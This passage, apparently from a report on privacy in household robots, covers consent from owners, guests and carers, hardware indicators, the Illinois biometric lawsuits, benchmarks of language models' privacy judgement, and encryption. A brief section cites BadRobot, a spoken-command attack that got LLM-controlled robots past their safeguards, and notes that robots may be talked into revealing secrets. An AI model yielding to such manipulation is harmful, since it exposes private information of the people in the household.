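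Unlike blurring, data minimisation can address these problems if the designer applies it to movement as well as to pictures. Engineers who want to know whether the robot drops things need a count of successful and failed fetches, not the path of the arm or the time it moved. No-go areas deserve the same care, because anyone who obtains a map of the places a household has closed to its robot learns where to look.

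## Notice and consent for owners, guests and passers-by

People near a robot may want to know what it records, agree to it or stop it, even if it records very little. Makers tend to offer only one of these, usually agreement through a form, and treat it as if it also provided the other two.

Notice means telling people what a device records, who receives the data and why. Consent is a person's permission for the recording, and it means little unless the person understood the request and could have refused. Control is the ability to stop or limit the recording in practice, regardless of any signed agreement.

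Notice, consent and control can each exist without the others. A sticker on an older woman's front door that reads "a robot with a camera works here" gives her carer notice, but nobody has asked for the carer's consent and she can't turn the camera off. The older woman herself consented when she tapped "accept" during set-up, but she had hardly any notice because she scrolled past the text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It’s like a pet... but my pet doesn’t collect data about me*, quote a 64-year-old who complained of "19 pages of privacy policy". A grandchild who drops a tea towel over the camera has control, although nobody has informed him or asked for his consent.

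A woman who agreed in March to a camera that watches for falls may not know, one evening in July, whether it is running while she undresses. A consent form can't show her this, so the robot has to indicate when the camera is on.

### "The owner agreed to the terms"

An owner's acceptance of a robot's terms makes recording in the home legitimate only if the owner understood the terms, can give permission on behalf of other people, and those people had a real chance to refuse. A maker that receives a complaint can cite the owner's acceptance with some justification, because hosts set rules about shoes and smoking that visitors accept by coming in.

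The carer never saw the terms. She probably learns about the robot on her first visit, when refusing means losing a client and perhaps the day's pay, so her silence is weak evidence that she agrees. European law treats employees' consent with caution for much the same reason. Her agency could tell her about the robot before she takes the job, and the robot could have a pause button that she may press while she washes the woman. These measures would not make her consent entirely free, but she could make a more informed choice and stop the most intrusive data collection.

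The grandchild is too young to consent for himself, and his grandmother is not his parent. *Is it always watching?* notes that the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act restricts the collection of data *from* children under 13 but does not cover data *about* them. The act may therefore protect what the boy tells the robot but not what its camera records when he runs past in his pyjamas. One participant in that study wanted the robot to ask before each use of their child's image. Children may also object to something a parent allows. When a mother in the study by Li and colleagues imagined sending a robot to check on her children in their rooms, her 11-year-old daughter said she would tell it to turn off.

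Suppose that the woman develops dementia. The maker can still say that she accepted the terms herself, but she may no longer remember that the robot has a camera, or may take it for a visitor. Her daughter could decide for her if the law gives her that authority, but the daughter is also the person who most wants the recording, because she worries about falls. In *Is it always watching?*, most participants were comfortable buying a robot for an elderly relative, and only a few raised privacy concerns about it. The participants' average age was 46, and the researchers did not interview the elderly relatives. If the woman covers herself or shuts the door whenever the robot comes in, her family should probably treat that as a refusal, even though she once accepted the terms.

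A passer-by has not accepted any terms or entered anyone's home. She could cross the road to avoid the robot, but only if she noticed it in time and guessed what it records. Rather than claim that she consented, a maker would do better to argue that people may film in public places, as many countries allow. That argument covers brief filming fairly well. It is much weaker if the robot measures her face and keeps the measurements, because people expect to be seen on the street but don't expect anyone to measure their faces.

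The owner's agreement can justify recording the owner if she understood it. Other people the robot records have never read that agreement, so they need protection that doesn't depend on it.

### What a light can prove

Some privacy protection can be built into the robot. *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* (Windl, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024) separates *interventions*, which physically prevent a sensor from working, from *awareness mechanisms*, which only indicate its state. Two devices that look the same can belong to different categories.

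In a low-cost design, software turns on the camera and its indicator light with separate commands, so a bug, an update or an intruder can start the camera without the light. A better design powers the light and the image sensor from the same line, so the sensor can't receive power without the light turning on. A careful design also shuts off the camera if the light burns out.

Some robots have a switch that cuts power to the camera, so no software can record from it. On others, the switch only signals the software to stop recording. An owner can't tell the two apart by pressing them, so she needs a published circuit diagram or an independent laboratory test to know which kind she has.

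| Device | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Light run by software | Nothing | Whether the camera is really off |
| Light on the sensor's power line | No power to the camera while the light is dark | Microphone, LiDAR, stored recordings |
| Sound or spoken announcement | Nothing | Whether the announcement is true; it does reach people who can't see the robot |
| Posture, such as a lowered head | The camera can't film what is behind it, for as long as the pose lasts | Other cameras, sound, the next movement |
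| Lens cover that a person closes | No pictures through that lens | Sound, depth, position |
| Switch that cuts a sensor's power | No new data from that sensor | Every other sensor, earlier recordings |
| One-touch pause | Depends on whether the button cuts power or asks software to stop | When recording resumes, and who can resume it |
| Guest mode | Nothing beyond what the software obeys | Whether it protects the guest or the host |
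| Sensors off by default | No recording until somebody acts, if the software obeys | Who may switch them on |

Letting people switch off a robot's camera can create safety problems. A robot that can't see shouldn't drive, so the switch that cuts its camera should stop its wheels too. If a carer pauses the robot while someone takes a bath and forgets to restart it, the fall detector stays off all night. Ending the pause automatically after half an hour solves this, but the camera could come back on while the person is still drying off. A chime a minute beforehand would help, but it would only warn them and wouldn't keep the camera off.

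By default, the reminder robot in *Designing Robots for Families* entered a privacy mode after the last reminder of the day and left it before the first one the next morning, so families did not have to remember to turn it on at night. They could also turn it on by hand, for a fixed time or for the rest of the day, using a button on the robot's screen. One parent kept it on during working hours because he handled confidential client information at home. Because the automatic mode's hours depended on the reminders, a family whose reminders ran from breakfast to bedtime benefited little from it.

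### Which signals people believe

Windl and colleagues first asked 90 people to rate how much 12 imagined assistants would worry them. The descriptions differed in how freely the assistant could move and how much it could do with its surroundings. Worry rose with both, and movement made the larger difference. Few of the interviewees in *Is it always watching?* had mentioned movement, but the survey drew attention to it by showing each person 12 descriptions that varied only in these two ways.

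The researchers then ran three focus groups with 22 people recruited through a university mailing list. Participants handled real devices, discussed scenarios such as reading medical files at the kitchen table with a robot nearby, and sketched ways for a robot to show that its camera, microphone or internet connection was off. The researchers merged the ideas into 86 patterns, of which 33 were interventions and 53 were awareness mechanisms.

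Participants' ideas ranged from ordinary lights to a soundproof box that blocks Wi-Fi and a robot that destroys itself. Several wanted a lock that the robot couldn't undo, because a robot that takes off its own microphone can put it back on. One said that lights required trust in the company. Another liked physical interventions because they worked without that trust: "Even if we can’t really trust the company – it’s a physical barrier." Participants also noted that with the microphone, camera and connection all off, there is hardly any way to call the robot back, so someone has to walk over and press a button.

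In the last study, 1,720 people each read a one-sentence description of a single pattern and rated it on eight 100-point scales, including trust, privacy and how disturbing it was, which gave each pattern 20 ratings. Eight of the ten best patterns were interventions, including a cover over the camera, a physical switch, an unplugged microphone cable and a return to the charging dock. The other two were hand gestures. The worst included a robot that covers its ears, one that faces the wall and one that parks against a pillow to muffle its microphone. Participants found the self-destructing robot by far the most disturbing, though they rated it well on privacy and trust.

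The remaining 80 patterns formed one large cluster with similar scores, so their order isn't very reliable. On the 100-point privacy scale, the middle half of the ratings for a typical pattern spanned about 50 points. With only 20 ratings per pattern, an average could easily be 15 points too high or too low, which is enough to reorder most of the list.

A bigger difficulty is that the survey measured only what participants believed. Its wording told them that an intervention physically prevented recording, and they had no robot to check this on. Two of the ten best patterns were blocking the robot's movement and disabling its rotation, both supposedly to stop the camera from recording, but a camera that can't turn still films whatever is in front of it. The charging dock has the same flaw, since a robot can listen while it charges. Windl and colleagues say that they did not consider technical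 feasibility and recommend testing the patterns with prototypes. Until someone does, the results are a good guide to what reassures people, but a maker could also use them to reassure people without protecting them.

Lens covers and pulled plugs seem to reassure people largely because they are familiar. Gestures borrowed from human manners did less well when they were supposed to block a sensor. One focus-group member, imagining a robot that covers its eyes, said, "Just turn off your camera, dude!" Covering a robot's ears may not block its microphone either, since the microphone can be somewhere else.

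### What households ask for and what they put up with

*Is it always watching?* reports video interviews with 19 American adults, held in spring 2024 and lasting 37 minutes on average. All the participants owned a smart home device and had used an AI chatbot. The researchers presented their robot as a real company's product and explained the deception afterwards. They did not use the words "privacy" or "security" until the last part of the interview, so anything participants said about them earlier was unprompted.

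Almost all participants raised such concerns unprompted, yet most worried little or not at all about a robot they would mainly use themselves. Some showed what researchers call *privacy resignation*, putting up with data collection as inevitable. One participant called what the big technology companies know about people "so terrifying", then described it as part of the social contract with those companies.

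People who tap "accept" out of resignation look the same in the maker's records as people who accept willingly, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of real consent. The sample probably also understates objections, because people who refuse to have smart devices at home could not take part.

When the researchers finally asked about privacy features, some participants wanted a light or sound whenever the robot collected data. A few wanted to cover or unplug its sensors, and one asked for a "kill switch". Other people's privacy came up less often. One participant who would be comfortable with the robot thought it might make a roommate "a little uncomfortable", and another wanted to keep house guests out of the robot's controls.

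In summer 2025, Li and colleagues brought 15 whole households, 36 people aged 3 to 67, to a laboratory furnished as a living room. Participants marked on their own floor plans where a robot could go, talked through scenarios and designed features. A researcher in the room steered a real robot so that it could immediately act out suggestions, such as leaving the room.

Almost all the households wanted physical controls, such as an off button, a lens cover or removable storage. Several people said they did not really believe that a smart speaker had stopped listening until they unplugged it. Participants also suggested a camera that stays off by default and a privacy mode in which the robot works without recording. They disagreed about signals. Some wanted a discreet icon, while others preferred a robot that asks aloud before it enters a room. One mother liked the robot's face because it reminded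 her that the robot might be listening.

Controlling what a robot collects takes work, and many participants knew it. In one couple, the man said that repeatedly telling a robot not to collect things was "a little too much". The woman concluded that if she bought such a robot, she would accept the risks and let the company have the data. She also expected to feel bad about turning it off, as she might with a pet. An off switch can't guarantee privacy if its owner feels too rude to press it. A protective default would work better in that home because nobody would have to do anything.

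About half of the households wanted to restrict what guests could do with the robot, largely because a guest might see the family's data or blame the family for the robot's mistakes. Li and colleagues therefore recommend a guest mode that blocks guests from seeing the household's data and from giving the robot tasks without permission. This protects the hosts but doesn't stop the robot from filming the guest. Some participants went further and proposed unplugging the robot or requiring the guest's consent, and a couple in their sixties planned to explain what it could and couldn't do and let visitors decide. A guest mode that protected guests too would stop recording, and a person would turn it on at the door so that the robot didn't have to scan faces to spot guests.

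These participants spent at most two hours with a robot, and most of them were white and well educated. The families in *Designing Robots for Families* lived with one for four days and were fairly relaxed about privacy. This was partly because the robot kept to an agreed area and partly because it seemed no worse than the devices they already had, which seems a lot like resignation.

In the same deployment, a boy was reading a book with a friend when the robot rolled up and reminded him about screen time. The robot uploaded pictures with people in them, so it probably sent a picture of the friend outside the house. The adults in the family had signed consent forms and the children had agreed aloud, but their consent did not cover the friend, who was visiting.

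### Consent and the right to sue in Illinois

Ferrero (2025), in *Identifiable to Whom?*, calls Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) the most powerful American law on biometric data, meaning data from people's biological characteristics. According to the consultancy Analysis Group, the act covers fingerprints, retina and iris scans, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, for what purpose and for how long, and must get written consent. Collecting the data without that consent can cost the company money.

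People can enforce these duties themselves by claiming $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. Fixed sums matter because few people could put a dollar value on a scan of their own hand. One negligent violation for each of 10,000 customers would come to $10 million.

On October 9, 2026, two Chicago customers filed proposed class actions in Cook County against Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics, whose robots deliver food in the city. Oberoi describes the claims in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers’ hands and face*. Mitchell Breidinger received a DoorDash order from a Coco robot in September 2025, and Barry Schain received three Uber Eats orders from Serve robots. Both allege that cameras and LiDAR measured their faces and hands in three dimensions as they unlocked the compartment. They also allege that the companies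 kept the data to train AI and shared it, Coco with OpenAI and Serve with third parties through licences.

Neither man had asked for a robot, according to TechRadar's *Chicago lawsuits claim delivery robots collected personal information without authorization*. A company could argue that they had accepted the delivery app's terms, but those terms would have to include consent to a robot the customer didn't choose and to scans that the men say nobody mentioned.

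The companies deny the allegations in different ways. Coco says it has "not collected biometric data in Chicago" and so has never shared any. Examining the robots' stored data and software should settle that factual dispute. Serve says it uses cameras and sensors to navigate safely, that it does not use the data to identify individuals, and that its systems are not designed to do so or to build biometric profiles. How much this helps Serve depends on how a court interprets the act.

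One reading of the law is bad for Serve. The law firm Troutman reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss a claim against Maverick Transportation, holding that a plaintiff need not plead that a company used the data for identification. Ferrero describes a later decision that went the other way, in which a federal appeals court dismissed *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* because the face scan could not be used to identify the plaintiff. Together, the rulings suggest that whether a company's data could identify someone matters more than whether the company intends to use them that way. Neither ruling binds the Illinois state court hearing the delivery cases.

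Serve would be safer if it could show that its measurements are too coarse to single anyone out. A LiDAR sensor across the street may record a face as only a handful of points, but a customer collecting an order is much closer, and the order has a name and address attached. Neely (2026), in *Delivery robots need consent and trust, not only cameras (Mashable)*, summarising a Mashable report, writes that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of linking the scans to those details. The latest reports, from October 2026, describe allegations and denials but no ruling.

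The plaintiffs allege that the robots scan the faces, hands and bodies of people they meet on the pavement as well as those of customers. A delivery app could show its customers a consent form before the robot sets off, but the robot has no way to collect a signature from everyone it passes. If the court decides that its sensors scan faces within the meaning of the act, the companies would have to stop those scans, whatever their customers had agreed to.

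## Whether a robot can judge what is private

A consent form settles some matters in advance, but nobody can list every question a visitor might ask a robot or everything the robot might find in a bedroom. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, now do much of the planning for experimental household robots. These are often vision-language models, which also take in images. Some researchers want these models to decide what a robot should look at, remember and repeat. One reason, according to Feng and colleagues, is that the same picture may be harmless in a warehouse and highly sensitive in a hospital room or a private home.

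With this kind of judgement, the model receives the scene, the conversation and perhaps some general instructions, and it produces a response that nobody wrote beforehand. The response may differ the next time the same situation arises. Fixed rules and user settings give the same result whenever the same conditions apply, but they do not cover situations that nobody foresaw. The maker writes a fixed rule before selling the robot, for example that it never says the name of a medicine aloud. The owner chooses a user setting, for example by ticking her daughter's name on a list of people who may ask about her tablets.

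An owner can't always tell how a robot's privacy setting works. A button marked "discreet mode" might cut off the loudspeaker in certain rooms, or it might only add a sentence to the model's instructions telling it to be tactful.

### What medicine does Grandma take?

Suppose the grandchild finds a packet of tablets beside the kettle and asks the robot what medicine his grandmother takes. If the robot tells him and he looks up the names, he will learn that she is incontinent. In the terms of contextual integrity, the robot is the sender, the boy is the recipient, his grandmother is the subject, and the names of her tablets are the information. She gave the robot those names so that it could remind her to take the tablets, and that arrangement doesn't cover telling her grandson.

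The boy needs to know that the tablets could make him ill. The robot can tell him that, ask him to leave the packet alone and suggest that he ask his grandmother. It has to word its refusal carefully, because "I can't discuss her bladder tablets" would reveal what they are for.

| Who asks | Purpose | A fitting answer |
|---|---|---|
| The grandchild | Curiosity | The tablets are dangerous for him, and he can ask his grandmother |
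| The carer, giving the morning tablets | To give the right ones | Names and doses for this morning |
| The carer, filling in a form for her agency | Staff records | Nothing, unless the woman agrees |
| The woman's doctor, on a visit | Treatment | The full list, with any missed doses |
| A caller who says he is her doctor | Unknown | Nothing, until she confirms who he is |

The carer appears twice, so a setting that lists who may ask is not enough. Other people in the room matter too, since the boy may overhear what the robot tells the carer. The benchmark *MuPPET* (2026) tests this problem by giving an assistant private information about its user and showing the same reply to several people.

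### What people want a robot to repeat

These answers are one interpretation of the norms, and other people might judge differently. Dietrich, Krüger and Weisswange (2023), in *What should a robot disclose about me?*, asked 155 people about an older man, David, whose robot tries to get visitors to help him. In one story, the robot has noticed David looking for his blood pressure medication and suggests that the visitor help him search. The researchers wrote 16 such stories, varied whether the visitor was family, a friend or someone David hardly knew, and dropped two implausible versions, leaving 46.

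For each version, participants chose the most appropriate of four robot behaviours: stating the information outright, putting it in more general terms, hinting at it without words (with a symbol on its screen, for instance), or doing nothing. They chose general terms 44% of the time, outright statements 21%, wordless hints 18% and doing nothing 17%. A system that only decides whether or not to tell would therefore leave out the behaviour participants chose most often.

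Participants accepted more disclosure to family than to friends, but Dietrich and colleagues found no significant difference between friends and near-strangers. Participants ranked health as the most sensitive kind of information, yet they let the robot say more about David's health than about his moods or daily activities. The researchers suggest this may be because the robot had always learned about moods and activities by watching David, while he had told it some of the health information himself. If so, the robot would have to keep track of how it learned each fact.

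Nearly two thirds of the participants were under 30, and just over half lived in Portugal. They may have put themselves in the place of the visiting son or daughter, who might want to know more than David would like. The 2023 stories also included no carers or doctors, so they can't confirm the other rows of the table. In *Rules for Robots*, Xi and Oehlberg (2026) designed privacy and access rules for social robots with older adults themselves.

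Before they used language models for this, researchers wrote people's privacy preferences into rules. *CONFIDANT* (2022) describes a controller whose rules came from a survey and took account of the topic, the mood of the conversation and the relationship between the speakers. In a test with 95 people, participants rated a robot with the controller as more trustworthy and more aware of privacy than one without it. This was a weak test, because the other robot had no privacy controls.

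### Always choosing the private option

Sullivan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making*, compared language models with people. They wrote 50 household scenes, such as a father singing along to a children's film with his daughter as the robot rolls in. Each of 450 Americans read three scenes, rated how private each one was and answered 14 questions about what the robot should do. Whatever the rating, they most often wanted the robot to share data only with people to whom the data were directly relevant, which still requires someone or something to work out who those people are.

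Ten models from early 2025 then answered the same questions. On the questions with two possible answers, six of the models, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, had the same micro F1 score of 0.868, which here is the share of answers that matched people's. They tied because each always chose the more protective option, which people had chosen 86.8% of the time.

A second score, macro F1, gives rare answers the same weight as common ones. It averages the scores for each option, which combine how often the model was right when it chose that option with the share of people's choices of that option that it matched. A model that always protects gets 2 × 0.868 ÷ (1 + 0.868), or about 0.93, for the common option and 0 for the rare one. The average is about 0.46, which is what the six models scored.

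A robot that is always cautious in effect follows a fixed rule, but it needs far more resources to run than the rule itself would. It would also fail to tell the carer which tablets to give when she asks.

The models did better when the prompt included one person's answers to a different scene. Macro F1 on the two-option questions rose by about 20 points on average, and the best model, GPT-o3, reached 0.711. Part of the gain came from copying. Grok 3, whose answers the researchers examined closely, repeated all the earlier answers in 42% of cases. The prompt also included that person's privacy rating for the new scene, which a robot in a real house would not have.

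Larger models that run on a company's servers generally did better than models small enough to run on a robot. A household that wants better judgement may therefore have to send descriptions of its private moments to those servers.

### From answering questions to choosing actions

A model that answers survey questions well may still act badly. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) introduces EAPrivacy, a benchmark that tests this with more than 400 computer-generated scenarios and 16 models. The models read a structured description of each room and notes such as "5 people at table", but saw no pictures. Scores from October 2025 varied widely between the four kinds of task.

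In the simplest task, a model had to list the sensitive objects on a piece of furniture that held one private item, such as a passport, among up to 30 ordinary ones. The models found the private item in 26% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the amount of clutter. Fourteen of the 16 models also tended to list things like knives and glass cups, treating "sensitive" as meaning dangerous or fragile. That is a reasonable reading of the word, so clearer instructions might raise these scores.

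In the next task, the right action depended on the situation. For example, a robot may clean an empty office but not one where people are holding a private meeting. The model chose between three actions that human raters had judged appropriate, neutral or inappropriate. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, choosing the appropriate action 59% of the time, while GPT-4o mini did so 18% of the time. Guessing would give 33%. Most wrong choices were neutral rather than inappropriate actions.

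The models did worst when an order conflicted with something they should have inferred. For example, a model learns that someone has hidden a present on a desk, and is then told to clear the desk. Depending on the model, 71% to 98% of plans disturbed the hidden item, and the figure for GPT-5, set to reason at length, was 78%. Yet when GPT-5 had to pick from three prepared actions, only one of which disturbed the item, it chose correctly every time. Guessing would avoid the bad action two times in three, but a perfect score still suggests that GPT-5 could recognise the right action without putting it into a plan it wrote itself, and a robot in a house has to write its own plans.

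Models did much better in emergencies, such as a cry for help from a neighbour's flat. In 81% to 95% of cases they correctly judged whether an action was right to put safety before privacy, and in at least 95% they chose the better of two actions.

The answers treated as correct came from five university researchers who knew American norms. Where these researchers disagreed, the models tended to agree with each other. A robot that always gives the same answer to a question on which people disagree will be wrong for many households.

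### Newer models, with pictures and sound

In May 2026, Wang, Shen and colleagues repeated the exercise in a simulator that supplied images, video and sound (*How Far Are VLMs from Privacy Awareness in the Physical World?*). They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the scenarios that came with the human ratings from 2025, the best score for choosing the right action rose only to 65% (Qwen 3.5), and GPT-5.4 scored 64%.

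The models were sometimes too intrusive and sometimes too cautious. When a robot had to bring a resident a glass of water, nine of ten models chose to talk to the resident even if the resident was on a call. Several of the stronger models knocked at the door of an empty office or put off cleaning it.

One of the hidden-item scenarios is close to the case of the grandmother's tablets. A person says they don't want the children to see their pill bottles, because the children might ask about their health. Later, someone who did not hear this gives a broad order, such as to carry everything on the desk to a public filing cabinet. The model has to choose every acceptable action from three options, two harmless and one that exposes the secret. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose exactly the two harmless ones in 51% of cases, against 14% for random choice. Most other models scored below 30%, and the researchers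 give no GPT-5.4 score for this task. Gemini 3 Flash chose all three actions more than half the time, so it followed the order and exposed the bottles.

To check whether the models had misheard, Wang and colleagues replaced the sound with written text. The scores hardly changed, so the models had the information and carried out the order anyway.

In the simulator, judging privacy also conflicted with capturing less data. From a distance, models often missed private documents in a cluttered room. After up to three rounds of closer views, most found about 80% of them. The robot therefore often had to capture a document in more detail to recognise it as private. A camera that takes 16 × 16 pixel images would protect the document without any such judgement, but it would also leave the model with little information for judging privacy.

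Developers have since released newer models, which may do better. Training can also help. *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (Schneier, 2026) quotes research in which gains on artificial examples of information flows carried over to PrivacyLens, an established test of what AI assistants leak when they act for a user. PrivacyLens covers actions such as sending emails, so this is only indirect evidence about robots.

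### Conclusions drawn from harmless facts

A rule about medicine names doesn't cover what a robot can work out without them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Interaction in Embodied Intelligence Demands a Shift From Static Privacy Controls*, call this problem inferential privacy. A robot notices a special diet, a glucose monitor and an insulin pen, and concludes that the user has diabetes. The insulin pen alone nearly reveals the diagnosis, but the problem also arises with subtler signs. A robot could infer from extra laundry, a new mattress cover and more trips to the bathroom that a woman is incontinent, before she has told anyone.

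No maker can list every such combination in advance, and users are unlikely to ask for a setting to prevent inferences they don't know about. *Do Privacy Concerns About Social Robots Affect Use Intentions?*, a 2021 paper, cites interviews about a workplace robot called Snackbot, in which most participants didn't distinguish what the robot saw and heard from what it inferred.

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that robots learn each user's norms. They describe the robot's aim as choosing the way of behaving, π, that gives the highest expected total over time:

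π* = arg max E [ Σ γᵗ ( R_task(sₜ, aₜ) − λ × C_privacy(sₜ, Iₜ, aₜ) ) ]

At each moment *t*, *s* is the situation, including who is present and what kind of information is at stake; *a* is the action; and *I* is what the robot has inferred about the user. R_task is the reward for doing the task, and C_privacy is the penalty for loss of privacy. λ is how much this user cares about privacy compared with getting the task done, and γ makes later moments count for less.

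In an invented example, answering the boy's question might have a benefit of 1 and a privacy harm of 3. If λ, the weight given to privacy, is 0.5, the total is 1 − (0.5 × 3) = −0.5, so the robot should not tell him. Telling the carer might have a privacy harm of only 0.2, which gives a total of 0.9, so the robot answers her. For a woman who cares less about privacy, with a λ of 0.2, the total for the boy's question is 0.4, so the robot answers him.

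The robot would learn λ and the privacy costs from the people around it. They might give instructions ("never look at the documents on my desk"), correct it after a mistake ("that's private"), or show discomfort by lowering their voices or turning the robot away. Zhang and colleagues have not built or tested such a robot, and they list several open problems.

### What learning costs

The robot has to collect extra data to learn when it should limit its observation. For example, it can notice that someone has lowered her voice only if its microphone is on. A correction comes after the harm, since by the time the woman says "that's private", the boy has heard about her tablets. The robot would also build up a record of what she has tried to hide, which might interest a thief or a curious relative more than the pictures.

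The formula penalises the inference itself, which makes sense because the robot produces the sensitive information by inferring it. Training with this penalty could discourage a model from drawing sensitive conclusions. A related difficulty is that the robot may have to reach a conclusion before it can recognise it as sensitive.

The proposal is also unclear about whose norms the robot should learn. Zhang and colleagues mention a parent who wants to monitor a room and a teenager who doesn't want that. In the older woman's house, the daughter set up the robot and would probably correct it most often, while the carer may not feel entitled to correct it at all. A robot that learns from feedback would reflect the norms of whoever gives the most feedback. The researchers also warn that people could deliberately train a robot to ignore ethical limits.

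Learned norms may not carry over to new situations either. Zhang and colleagues describe a robot that learns a rule in a home office and fails when a guest is there. Sullivan and colleagues found in 2025 that one person's relaxed answers about one scene led Grok 3 to recommend too little protection in another.

An inspector can read a fixed rule and check that the software obeys it. If the rule is that medicine names must never reach the loudspeaker, a test with a list of names should show whether it holds. Checking a learned norm means asking many questions and assuming that the robot would handle untested ones the same way. If every robot learns from its own household, a robot that has spent a year in someone's kitchen will behave differently from the one that passed in the laboratory. Removing a single thing a robot has learned is also hard, and Zhang and colleagues count verifiable erasure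 among the unsolved problems.

*A contextual architecture for privacy aware robot behavior* proposes a middle course, in which users state their wishes in ordinary language and the robot interprets them as situations arise. The woman could then read and change her own rule, "don't talk about my health in front of the children". But a model would still decide whether a remark about the laundry counts as talking about her health.

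### Limits that don't depend on judgement

Some researchers want robots to learn privacy from data, and worry that rigid boundaries between a robot's parts would lose the benefits of training the whole system together. Fan and colleagues, who proposed the SPINE framework with its four privacy levels, answer that robots act in the physical world, where harm may be irreversible, and that a designer should not rely on "the hope that a model will 'behave'". They want verifiable guarantees built into the architecture.

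They consider three kinds of adversary. The first is a cloud provider that runs the service properly but looks at the data it receives, and the second is an insider with access to stored logs and maps. A robot's good judgement about what to say aloud doesn't stop either of them, because they already have the data. The third is an observer who draws conclusions from the robot's behaviour, and good judgement could help there.

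In one of their measures, local software replaces the name of a medicine with a general class of object before a spoken order leaves the robot. If the woman asks for her bladder tablets, the cloud model receives a request to fetch a medicine box, and the robot works out locally which box she means. The provider learns what she takes only if the local software fails to recognise the name.

That exception applies to much of the framework. SPINE can tighten its protection only if the robot recognises what is happening, as with the dressing changed in the living room. The guarantee therefore depends on the robot's judgement, unless the trigger is something simple like a door or a switch.

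| Failure | Limits built into the robot | Judgement by a model |
|---|---|---|
| An employee watches video from the bedroom | Prevent it if the camera had no power, or if the video never left the robot | Doesn't help once the video is stored |
| The robot tells the boy what the tablets are | Prevent it by blocking medicine names, but also block the carer's question | Can refuse him and answer her, though not reliably |
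| The robot works out an illness from small signs | Prevent it only by deleting the signs before they add up | May keep the conclusion quiet, but nobody can be sure |
| The robot interrupts a private conversation | Prevent it only in set rooms or at set hours | Can respond to the moment; the best model chose well in 65% of cases in May 2026 |
| Someone talks the robot into revealing a secret | Hold whatever the person says | May give way |

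Some evidence supports the last row. Wang and colleagues cite BadRobot, an attack that used spoken commands to get robots controlled by language models past their safeguards. The attack aimed to cause harmful actions rather than extract secrets, but if spoken commands can make a model do something dangerous, they can probably also make it reveal private information.

Fixed limits should determine what the robot can record and transmit, and a model can then decide within those limits when the robot should keep quiet or turn away. If the model can only add protection, its mistakes can make the robot unhelpful but can't switch on a camera in the bathroom. The carer would get too few answers, so the woman could change a setting to give her access to the medicine list. Paramedics can't wait for a setting to be changed or rely on a model's judgement, but a printed list in an envelope by the front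 door would be enough for them.

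## Encryption and protection against tampering

Even a robot that analyses its pictures on board has to send some data out of the house, such as a fall alert or a video call with a doctor, and receive software updates and commands. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read them. Integrity means that nobody can alter data, commands or software without detection. A robot needs both, and encryption alone doesn't guarantee integrity.

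### Who holds the keys

Suppose the daughter opens the robot's live video on her phone. Encryption in transit protects the video while it travels between two machines, usually with TLS (Transport Layer Security), which also protects web pages. The robot encrypts the video and sends it to the maker's server, which decrypts it and encrypts it again for the phone. A neighbour or an internet provider sees only scrambled data, but the maker's server can read the video.

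Encryption at rest protects recordings and other data stored on a robot's drive from a thief who removes the drive. A running robot needs the key to use its own files, so encryption gives little protection against someone who has already broken into the system.

With end-to-end encryption, only the robot and the daughter's phone hold the keys. The maker's server passes on data that it can't read, so the maker has no readable video to show a reviewer or give to a court.

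| Protection | Who can still read the video |
|---|---|
| In transit only | The maker, its staff, anyone who breaks into its servers or steals a disk |
| At rest only | Anyone listening on the network, and anyone inside the running system |
| In transit and at rest | The maker, staff with access, intruders on its servers |
| End to end | The daughter, anyone with her unlocked phone, an intruder on the robot |

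Companies sometimes describe ordinary encryption in transit as "end-to-end", counting their own server as one of the ends. A buyer can check this claim by asking which devices hold the keys. If the maker's cloud model analyses the robot's pictures, the maker can view them.

In a good design, each robot generates its own keys inside a security chip, and the private key never leaves it. The user's phone does the same, and the two devices exchange only public keys, which can encrypt messages but not decrypt them. The user can make this exchange in person by scanning a code on the robot's screen. If the devices instead got these keys from the maker's server, whoever controls the server could substitute their own keys and read every message.

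She may also lose her phone. If the maker keeps a spare key, the maker can watch the video too. She needs a spare only for archived video, because she can restore the live feed by scanning the code again with a new phone. The safest spare may be a recovery code on paper, kept somewhere the carer and visitors won't find it.

### One message, step by step

Authenticated encryption protects secrecy and integrity together. Say the robot sends the daughter "fall, bedroom, 03:12".

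1. The robot and the phone already share a secret *key*, for example 256 random bits that they agreed on when they connected.
2. The robot picks a *nonce*, a number it has never used with this key, such as a message counter. The nonce need not be secret.
3. From the key and the nonce, the robot produces a stream of random-looking bits and combines them with the message. The result is the *ciphertext*.
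4. From the key, the nonce and the ciphertext, it calculates a short code called the *tag*.
5. The phone receives the nonce, ciphertext and tag, and calculates the tag itself. If the two tags differ, it discards the message. If they match, it decrypts the message.

Without the authentication tag, someone on the network could change the message even if they couldn't read it. In this kind of encryption, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message, which can be enough to turn 03:12 into 03:13.

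The nonce matters because equal messages should not look equal. Some older methods split data into blocks and always encrypt equal blocks equally. Here is what an eavesdropper would see if the robot reported the woman's location every hour, with invented and shortened codes:

| Time | Location | Equal blocks, equal code | New nonce each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | BEDROOM | 9F2C | 41D7 |
| 02:00 | BEDROOM | 9F2C | C80E |
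| 03:00 | BATHROOM | 37A1 | 5B93 |
| 04:00 | BEDROOM | 9F2C | E26A |
| 05:00 | BATHROOM | 37A1 | 0D4F |

The third column shows, without any key, that she left the room she sleeps in twice. The fourth shows nothing of the kind.

Good encryption fails if every robot uses the same key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to guess. But if a manufacturer puts the same key in 10,000 robots, anyone who buys one and extracts the key can read what all 10,000 encrypt with it.

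### The Unitree G1

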